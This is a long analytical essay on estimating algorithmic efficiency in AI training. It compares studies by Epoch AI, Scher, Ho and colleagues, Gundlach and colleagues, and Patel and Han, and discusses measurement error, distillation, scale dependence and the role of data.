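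Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but this does not prevent developers from training for the tests. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the seven-month estimate above understates the lag.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for such effects in a separate capability scale, built from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks serve as anchors that link older and newer models. Zhu could run one test of differential functioning on nine of the anchors, and six functioned differently for models released at different times, a pattern consistent with leaked questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, which had a correlation of 0.998 with the original ranking.

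The spacing of the scale changed much more, which mattered because Zhu was using the scale to measure how fast AI services become cheaper at constant quality. The calculation relates the logarithm of a model's price to its capability, then subtracts the price increase that higher capability would justify. Without the six anchors, the contribution of rising capability fell to 47% of its previous value when Zhu used the best estimate of each model's capability. Removing the anchors must have changed some capability gaps relative to others, because stretching or shrinking the whole scale would have changed the estimated price of one unit of capability in the opposite proportion, leaving the contribution the same.

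### Carrying measurement error forward

This approach treats the best estimates as if they were data. The standard error of the resulting price trend is too small because it reflects the scatter of prices but not the uncertainty about capability. The same problem affects any study that puts ECI scores into a regression.

One remedy is to draw a plausible capability for every model from the range that its benchmark scores allow, run the whole calculation with those values, and repeat. The standard formula for combining the results, when there are many draws, is

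total variance = average variance within a draw + variance between draws.

Suppose each run gives a trend with a standard error of 0.10, and the trends from different draws have a standard deviation of 0.15. The correct standard error is √(0.10² + 0.15²), or 0.18. An analyst who used only the best estimates would report 0.10.

Zhu chose this method in advance for the main result. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average logarithm of the price per token rose by 0.07 a year, while the rise in capability was worth 0.58 a year. The logarithm of the quality-adjusted price therefore fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which means the price fell by about 40% a year.

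The draws also weaken the estimated link between price and capability. Zhu based them on benchmark scores alone, so the random part of each draw is unrelated to the model's price. As a result, the estimated link is 0.61 times as strong as with the best estimates. Without this bias, the contribution of capability would be 0.58/0.61, or 0.95, and prices would have fallen by about 0.88 a year. Regression calibration, which replaces each estimate with the expected true value, gives a fall of between 0.63 and 0.79. Basing the draws on price as well as benchmark scores could avoid the bias, but it would require an assumption about how price and capability are related.

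The effect of removing the six suspect anchors also depends on the treatment. Removing them lowers the estimated fall by 0.51 with the best estimates and by 0.40 with regression calibration, and both intervals exclude zero. With repeated draws, the reduction is 0.17 and the interval runs from −0.32 to 0.67. Across all three treatments, with and without the six anchors, the estimated fall ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 a year. The choice of treatment and anchors therefore adds about as much uncertainty as the statistical error within the main estimate.

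Epoch AI estimates its trend lines in a similar way, by refitting the index to 500 random resamples of its data and calculating the trend in each. This is better than combining the published intervals of individual models, because models that took the same benchmarks share errors. If the fit overestimates a benchmark's difficulty, it overrates every model that did well on it. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with intervals that overlap almost completely, but their order could be more certain than the overlap suggests if most of their errors are shared. The resamples show how often each model comes out ahead. Shared errors also matter in calculations that use the index as both a product of research and an input to it, because one error then affects both sides of the equation.

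## Compute needed for a fixed capability: efficiency read from successive models

The most direct way to estimate algorithmic efficiency, A, is to compare the training compute, T, of models that are equally capable on a common scale. The analyst chooses a level of capability, lists the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to log₁₀ T against release date. If log₁₀ T falls by 1 a year along that line, A grows tenfold a year. This requires no formula for how capability responds to compute, but each line depends on a few models and on the level chosen.

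### AlexNet's accuracy for less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image classifiers. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, whose top five predictions included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet test images. They trained later designs, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. By 2019, the compute required had fallen 44-fold, so A had doubled about every 16 months, or grown roughly 1.7-fold a year.

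The designs saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much compute, so it used 4.3 times less compute in total. EfficientNet, the last in the series, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the compute per pass.

The measured gain depends on details of training. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the step size shrink more smoothly when training later networks, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 with no meaningful effect on final accuracy.

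A harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, gave almost the same doubling time, 17 months. But the model that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to published classifiers implies that the doubling time varies much more with the target. When the target is a correct first guess on 60% of images, compute requirements halve every 7.7 months, or fall threefold a year. At 84% they halve every 5.4 months. At 88%, close to the best accuracy in the data, they halve every 0.67 months, which would be a 250,000-fold fall in a year. The last figure mostly reflects how far early designs were from reaching 88%.

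A line that starts with AlexNet also leaves out the research that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown thought that a new capability might embody an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more over its predecessors. They still multiplied their measured 25-fold gain up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this part of their work speculative. The calculation uses the fall in compute needed for an old capability to measure progress on the newest ones, where efficiency may improve at a different rate.

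### Scher's lines for language models

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) covers language models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, after correcting some entries, and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He kept the models with the more reliable compute estimates and drew a line for each minimum score, with the minimum scores spaced 5 points apart.

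| Minimum score | Models on the line | Yearly growth of A | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6× | 0 |

Scher weights each line by his own judgement of how informative it is. The weighted average of the yearly falls in log₁₀ T is 1.76, so A grows by a factor of 10^1.76, or 57, a year, which he rounds to 60. The median of the twelve lines gives a factor of 16 a year.

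Much of the gap between these figures comes from the 45-point line. Without it, the weighted average drops to 1.39, or about 25 times a year. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that a week of research did not produce that reduction. Even without Grok 3, the line implies growth of more than 3,000 times a year. The 10-point line is even more sensitive to individual models because it has only three. Its implied growth ranged from 1.15 times to ten million times a year, depending on which model Scher left out.

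The lines are also not independent. GPT-4 is the first model on each of the first four lines, even though it scores 21.5, because the dataset lacks either a compute estimate or a score for weaker models that came earlier. More than three months before GPT-4, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 8.3, so the 5-point line probably starts too high and falls too steeply.

Errors in the compute estimates add a bias, because the method always picks the lowest figure. Suppose ten models all used the same amount of compute, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates will be too low by a factor of about 2.9. An analyst who saw the models arrive one by one would record an almost threefold improvement that never happened. Early versions of Scher's analysis showed efficiency growing about 200 times a year, until he found that a couple of models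 had wrong entries in the database.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B drove the result, because their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak algorithms. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 44 times a year from the weighted average and 16 from the median, and Shah withdrew the objection. Shah still considered the method unreliable because the results varied so much, and added that developers of later models may have trained more heavily for the benchmarks. The dataset also lacks many proprietary models, including OpenAI's o1. Scher thinks o1 reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly used less compute, in which case adding it would make the trend line for that level less steep.

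After considering other studies, Scher put growth at 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025 after training on an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher forecast that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, one twentieth as much. Shah's forecast was 3 × 10²³, about one thirteenth, so they disagreed more about how to interpret the data than about what the data would likely be. Checking the forecast would require scoring the 2026 models on the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change.

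### Four answers from one dataset

In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues estimated A by several methods from the same collection of capability scores, release dates and compute estimates. Most of the methods use the relation

yearly growth of A = 10^(yearly gain in capability at fixed compute ÷ k),

where k is the gain in capability from a tenfold increase in compute. The table converts their values of k to this unit. The value in the third row follows from the other two figures in that row.

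| Method | k | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Yearly growth of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from all models, ignoring date | 0.51 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) |
| k from Llama model families (main estimate) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Regression of capability on compute and date | 0.28 | 0.37 | 20× (7× to 40×) |
| Direct observation | not used | not used | 10× (2× to 400×) |

The main estimate comes from three families of Llama models, with four models each. Within each family, Meta used the same training recipe but different amounts of compute, which keeps algorithms fixed. The first two families imply that A grows fivefold and fourfold a year, respectively. Llama 3.1 has a k of only about 0.28 and implies twentyfold growth. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, but kept Llama 3.1 because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

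Fitting one line through all models, regardless of date, makes k too large. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so the estimated effect of compute includes the effect of better algorithms. Adding the release date to the regression removes this shared trend, but the estimate of k then relies on differences between models released at about the same time. Developers chose those differences, which creates the selection bias that Whitfill describes. Because k is in the exponent, moderate differences in k produce estimates of efficiency gains that range from 2.7 to 20 times a year.

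Ho and colleagues also estimated efficiency growth by direct observation, which is Scher's method with bands of capability in place of minimum scores. The median over ten bands is 10-fold growth a year. Growth is 300-fold a year for the band from 1.3 to 1.6 on the paper's scale but 10-fold for the band from 1.4 to 1.7, a shift of only about 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues considered this method less reliable than their main one and put it in an appendix. Scher replied that direct observation uses more models than the twelve behind the main estimate of k.

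### A fivefold saving in one month

Lines with few models are unstable partly because of the way analysts convert a saving into an annual rate:

yearly growth of A = (compute of earlier model ÷ compute of later model)^(12 ÷ months between them).

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute. The formula gives an annual efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. It would have given 25-fold if the releases had been six months apart, and 5-fold if they had been a year apart.

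The fivefold difference arose because the two companies had worked separately for years and one used compute more efficiently, not because OpenAI discovered a fivefold saving in that month. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability, while the algorithmic progress they all share came to 7.5-fold over the whole sample. Comparing models from different companies over a short interval therefore mostly measures differences between the companies. Comparisons over longer periods reduce this problem, but few benchmarks stay informative long enough to allow them.

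### Compute that the count leaves out

Even a long line with many models can overstate A if T omits part of the compute. Distillation is the clearest case. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model and then 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train a small one to match it. Counting only the small model's training, as is usual, gives a 33-fold saving. If the small model's total includes the large model's training, there is no saving. Dividing the large model's compute equally among ten such small models gives each a total of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a saving of about 8-fold.

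Synthetic data, text generated by one model to train another, has the same effect. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho points out that distillation also breaks the definition of effective compute. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation makes it possible to reproduce its capability with less compute, but does not let a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP exceed that capability.

For this reason, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them changed the result only from 6× to 5× a year, but this is weak evidence that distillation matters little. Developers often do not disclose whether they used it, so the excluded group may be incomplete. Even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Scher argues that distilled models belong in the data when the question is how little compute others need to catch up, since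 they can normally learn from existing models. This depends on access, which a leading company can restrict.

Most compute estimates also cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but the benchmark scores include the benefits of post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and to reason. If an older model had almost no post-training and a newer one used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, the usual count overstates the gain in A by a factor of two. Scher believes post-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in his data, with Grok 4 an exception. Little public data exists to check this. Ho found only three figures for post-training itself, from a 2023 study of individual techniques by Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy, and a 2025 analysis of early reasoning models by Ho and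 Berg.

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which T does not include. To check his trend, Scher compared two Alibaba models. About 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeded its scores with one eleventh of the training compute, which would be a 47-fold gain in a year. But the newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the tests, and running the tests cost roughly $38 instead of $3.40. The versions without post-training had very similar capabilities, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the saving in pre-training compute. Scher thinks the cost of running a model matters little when the concern is catastrophic misuse, because a single task is cheap. Shah replied that it does matter for economically useful tasks.

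### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher separates two quantities that people call algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements raise the capability of the best models for a given growth in compute. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly in successive models, but frontier progress depends on what would have happened if developers had scaled up old algorithms, which nobody observes.

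Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can distil the leader's model, copy its methods, and know that the goal is possible. But frontier efficiency gains could also be larger. If extra compute brings little improvement at the frontier, the old algorithm could need an enormous multiple of the compute to match a new one.

*Is there "Secret Sauce"* finds that the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold, through a mixture of shared progress, advantages of particular developers and features of individual models. At the frontier, though, most of the improvement came from training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold. A developer who stopped adding compute therefore could not count on advancing the frontier as fast as others had reduced the compute needed for older capabilities.

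Catch-up is the relevant rate for a legal limit on training compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls a thousandfold in 6.3 years. At a factor of 60 each year, the same fall takes 1.7 years. *The Closing Window* gives these two rates as the ends of its range, but they come from different kinds of study. The lower rate is for pre-training between 2012 and 2023, and the upper rate is Scher's weighted average.

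### How far the estimates confirm one another

Ho's essay collects the published estimates. Those from Davidson and colleagues and from Ho and Berg are one-off gains, and the others are yearly gains.

| Source | Stage of training | Estimate | Interval or range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of language-model loss | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | Statistical model |
| Scher | Mostly pre-training | 16× median, 20× overall judgement | 2× to 200× (80%) | Lines through successive models |
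| Ho and colleagues, main model | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across families) | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Mostly pre-training | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | Mostly pre-training | 10× | 2× to 400× (range) | Lines through successive models |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) | Statistical model |
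| Davidson and colleagues | Post-training | 5× to 30× per technique | none | Rough calculation |
| Anthropic | Post-training | 3× | none | Informal guess |
| Ho and Berg | Post-training | 10× from early reasoning models | none | Lines through successive models |

Ho's best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, rests partly on the agreement between these approaches. He also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much training compute but does much worse on MMLU, a broad examination. Combined with the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, this gap implies that efficiency grew 2 to 5 times a year. His central figure troubles him, though, because it implies a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs don't look very different. He suspects that better data explains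 much of the gain, along with innovations that save more compute in larger training runs.

The six estimates for pre-training agree only loosely. Every rate from 7 to 40 times a year lies inside all six intervals, so the estimates are consistent with A taking anywhere from one year to nearly two to grow 40-fold. They also share sources of error. Three of the six come from one paper by Ho and colleagues. That paper and Scher's analysis both rely on compute estimates from Epoch AI, and all six estimates use models whose developers chose how much compute to use.

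Averaging does not remove a shared error. If each of n estimates has a shared error with variance s² and a separate error with variance u², their average has an error variance of

s² + u²/n.

Suppose the error shared by all the estimates is typically a factor of 2, and each estimate's separate error is also typically a factor of 2. A single estimate is then typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7, and the average of six by a factor of about 2.1. Adding more studies of the same kind could not bring the typical error below a factor of 2.

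Similar numbers can also describe different things. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists an eight-month halving time from Epoch AI, a guess of 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3 times a year from a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI's figure is for training compute, while Gundlach and colleagues started from the price of running models and removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. A developer can reduce one without reducing the other, for instance by training a small model for longer so that it is cheaper to run, so the similarity between these two figures is little evidence that either is right.

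*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the accuracy that the best models achieve with a fixed amount of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, the upper boundary fitted to earlier models still described later ones, with a coverage error below 2%. On mathematical reasoning, later models kept exceeding the boundary fitted to earlier ones. If the boundary for a task does not move, A for that task is barely growing, at least among the best models at each level of compute. A single yearly growth rate for A would then depend heavily on how many mathematics tests the capability index contains.

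Later publications have mostly reused the older numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four earlier estimates. These include the ones for image classifiers and language-model loss, and one of 3.22 times a year based on the price of running models. For language-model loss, it uses the interval from the first version of the 2024 study, which is much narrower than the interval in the published version, so the pooled estimate gives that study more weight than its final results support.

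## Retraining old and new designs: innovations measured one at a time

Experiments avoid the selection bias in estimates from published models. Gundlach and colleagues trained language models with and without particular innovations and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They wanted to find out which design changes produced the 22,000-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, implied by the 2024 study of language-model loss.

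### Old parts in a modern model

An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component of a design and leaves the rest unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older component at a time, and retuned the size of the training steps for each version. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. That is a perplexity of 200, so these models predict text very badly by current standards.

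| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescale signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the training method | 1.67× to 1.87× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Simpler formula for rescaling signals | 1.09× |
| Newer schedule for shrinking the training steps | under 1.05× |

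The two figures for AdamW come from different versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues generally measured smaller savings than each method's inventors had claimed. They took some other estimates from the literature, such as a saving of at most a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network at a time. The tested changes account for less than a tenfold gain at this scale, and the untested ones account for less than another tenfold gain.

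Even these savings cannot simply be multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer with four older components at once. If the separate savings multiplied, the modern design would need 3.55 times less compute than this one, but the measured factor was only 1.33. They suggest that an old component performs worse in a modern model than among the parts it was designed to work with. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain, because 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give 2.7.

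When innovations interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which the analyst adds or removes them. Suppose innovation X alone makes an old design 1.25 times as efficient, Y alone makes it twice as efficient, and both together make it four times as efficient. An analyst who adds X first credits X with a factor of 1.25 and Y with 3.2, while one who adds Y first credits each with a factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale, X's share of the improvement is 16% in the first case and 50% in the second. An analyst who removes each one separately from the finished design measures factors of 2 for X and 3.2 for Y, which multiply to 6.4, more than the actual total of 4.

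One remedy is to average over every order, which gives X a third of the credit but requires training every combination, or 16 designs for four components. Gundlach and colleagues instead scale down the logarithms of all the savings by the same factor, so that the savings multiply to the measured total. With a total of 1.33, the saving from rotary encoding falls from 1.44 to about 1.09. This corrects the total, but the shares still come from the ablations.

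### Savings that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues next trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes on the same collection of web text. The smallest models had 1.6 million parameters and the largest Transformer had 29 million. They fitted a curve of the form

L = 1.9 + a/T^α

to the best loss L that each design achieved with training compute T. The constant 1.9 is the irreducible loss. In the revised paper, α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage over the LSTM widens.

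In the first version, the modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 26 times less at a loss of 4.4. Ho's essay for Epoch AI places these two points at 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which are the amounts of compute the Transformer used. If the saving follows a power law, its exponent is

ln(26/6.3) ÷ ln(30) = 0.42,

and the saving at any T is about 26 × (T ÷ (3 × 10¹⁶))^0.42. At 10²³ FLOP, that comes to about 14,000.

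Neither design changes between the two points, yet the saving rises fourfold. Compute at the frontier grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year. With this exponent, that growth alone would raise the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by a factor of 1.8 a year. If a statistical model uses the same saving at every scale, its estimate of new innovation would include this rise.

The order of attribution matters here too. Moving from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ raises effective compute 780-fold, because an LSTM would need 26 × 3 × 10¹⁶, or 7.8 × 10¹⁷, FLOP to match that Transformer. If the analyst changes the design first, the design accounts for a factor of 6.3 and the extra compute for a factor of 124. If the analyst increases compute first, the factors are 26 for the design and 30 for compute. On a logarithmic scale, the new design's share of the gain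 is 28% when it comes first and 49% when it comes second.

The second innovation with a strong scale effect is a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Under an earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's law, often called the Chinchilla law after the model trained to test it, implies that both should grow roughly threefold. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute saving from Hoffmann's formula rather than measuring it in an experiment. There is almost no saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it reaches a factor of 1.8 at 10²¹ and a factor of 7 at 10²³. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers corrected the rule only in 2022 partly because the mistake had wasted little compute until then.

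The first version of the paper extrapolates its results along the historical growth of frontier compute and accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributes a further factor of 2.6. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 3.2, which Gundlach and colleagues think could come from better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or many small innovations. The revised paper's central estimate is 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

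The near match is weaker support than it looks because the 22,000 is very uncertain. Byrnes also points out that the experiments omit some innovations, such as those that let models read longer texts, which should account for part of the 22,000. Ho and colleagues had estimated from published models that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, or a fifth of total progress on a logarithmic scale, but said this could be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

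### Five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments

Ho objects that the largest runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues draw their conclusions. The problem is worse for the LSTM because, according to Ho, its runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the fitted curves use only runs above 10¹⁶, so its slope depends on about one order of magnitude of compute. At the 26-fold point, an LSTM would have needed 7.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the Transformer's loss of 4.4, so that point seems to come from extrapolating the LSTM's curve, not from an actual run. The revised paper adds larger LSTMs, with up to 20.5 million parameters, but the experiments remain far below frontier scale.

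Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the second saving were 20 instead of 26, the exponent would be 0.34 and the saving at 10²³ FLOP would be about 3,300 instead of 14,000.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this sensitivity by changing the difference between the Transformer's and LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient *a* fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but those curves no longer pass through the measured losses. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

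The saving also depends on which design receives the 10²³ FLOP, because the curves have different slopes. On the revised curves, the saving is a factor of about 8,000 if the Transformer receives that compute and about 650 if the LSTM does. A forecaster who wants to know how much today's largest runs gain from the Transformer needs the first figure.

Tuning is another source of error, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues started with settings from an earlier study of LSTMs, then turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. This lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On their LSTM curve, that improvement equals the effect of about an eightfold increase in compute, which is more than the Transformer's advantage at the smallest scale.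 If better settings exist for larger LSTMs, the extrapolation overstates the Transformer's advantage. Extrapolating from small experiments is also risky, since researchers later traced the Kaplan rule's error partly to the small size of the experiments behind it.

Other evidence on scale dependence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, but earlier comparisons of several language and translation designs found little difference in slope. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. It is therefore plausible that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but the compute saving by a factor of thousands at the frontier is a projection that nobody has tested by training a large LSTM.

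### If compute stopped growing

In the extreme form of scale dependence, better algorithms are useless without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts two formulas for capability, C = A × T and C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms, T is compute, and both start at 1. Capability is measured in units of effective compute. In the second formula, algorithms that are ahead of the available compute add nothing until compute catches up.

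Suppose A and T both grow fourfold a year for two years, and then T stops while A continues.

| Year | A | T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 256 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 4,096 | 256 |

The two formulas produce the same record until year 2 and diverge immediately afterward, so no data from before the divergence could show which is right. Under the second formula, unused algorithms also accumulate during the pause. If compute resumed growing fourfold a year, capability would grow sixteenfold a year until T caught up with A.

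The LSTM comparison suggests something between the two. If compute stopped growing, the Transformer would keep its current advantage, but that advantage would stop growing too. New methods could still help if they saved compute at the existing scale.

The paper counters the pessimistic reading by arguing that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because compute was growing. A laboratory that expects ten times more compute next year has good reason to look for methods that work well at that scale. If its compute were fixed, it would instead look for ways to save compute at its current scale, and might find them. If so, the innovations researchers found depended more on what they were looking for than on what was available to find.

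Ho doubts that large savings at fixed compute are easy to find, since somebody would probably have found them already. But he notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence alone cannot explain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress would be ineffective if compute remained unlimited. One reason is that growing compute can keep increasing the value of methods already public.

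### Better text instead of better designs

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what analysts call algorithmic progress. His main example compares Qwen3 with Llama 2. He considers their designs and training methods almost identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the abilities benchmarks measure. Millidge also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell.

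Millidge says he is arguing from experience and offers no detailed evidence. Qwen3 also trained on more data, so part of its advantage comes from compute. But the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues can't test his claim, because they used the same web text throughout. They also measured loss, which depends on how predictable the text is, so losses on different collections are not comparable.

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe (from GPT-2 to OLMo-2) and one public text collection (from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb). They trained models on combinations of the two with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

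At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipe by a factor of 3.7, which supports Millidge. Patel and Han also report that the two effects hardly interact, since a model that adds a separate effect for each recipe and each data collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. However, multiplying the two compute savings gives 44, while the joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The separate savings therefore overstate the total, as they do in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, and can't be treated as data's and models' shares of what the field gained.

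The choice of benchmark also affects the result. The Pile, a 2020s collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than OpenWebText from 2019. Patel and Han think this is because their benchmarks mostly test English prose, and they expect very different data to do well on coding tests.

This experiment used an order of magnitude more compute than the runs of Gundlach and colleagues, but four orders of magnitude less than 10²³ FLOP. It included no LSTM, so it does not test the extrapolation from LSTM to Transformer. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering could even hurt large models, because they would have to train on the same text many times. Some larger experiments have tested data alone. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison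 at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which the best dataset reduced the compute needed by a factor of 10, though most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

Patel and Han also warn against treating the 3.7 as the full value of better designs. Much design research aims to keep very large training runs from failing or running out of memory. Those problems rarely arise in small runs, so solving them saves no compute there, even if a frontier run would be impossible without the solution.

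### Racing to a fixed loss

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Because the target stays the same, each new record measures progress directly. However, training time can fall without any saving in FLOP. Byrnes mentions that a newer version of the PyTorch library once made training 9% faster by itself. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds that such effects were relatively small and that savings in FLOP closely track the fall in training time. He estimates that algorithms improved about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed.

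*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a much larger figure. According to a footnote, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. The footnote does not specify whether the hardware stayed the same. If it changed, part of the 700-fold reduction came from faster chips.

Nanochat, a public training program by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 chips at a cost of about $43,000, whereas nanochat takes 3 hours on 8 newer chips and costs $73. Training time fell 56-fold, chip-hours 224-fold, and cost nearly 600-fold. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, running the hardware more efficiently by 2.5, and better data by 8. Under the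 definition of A used for training compute, only the algorithms and data would count, so the gain would be 40-fold rather than nearly 600-fold.

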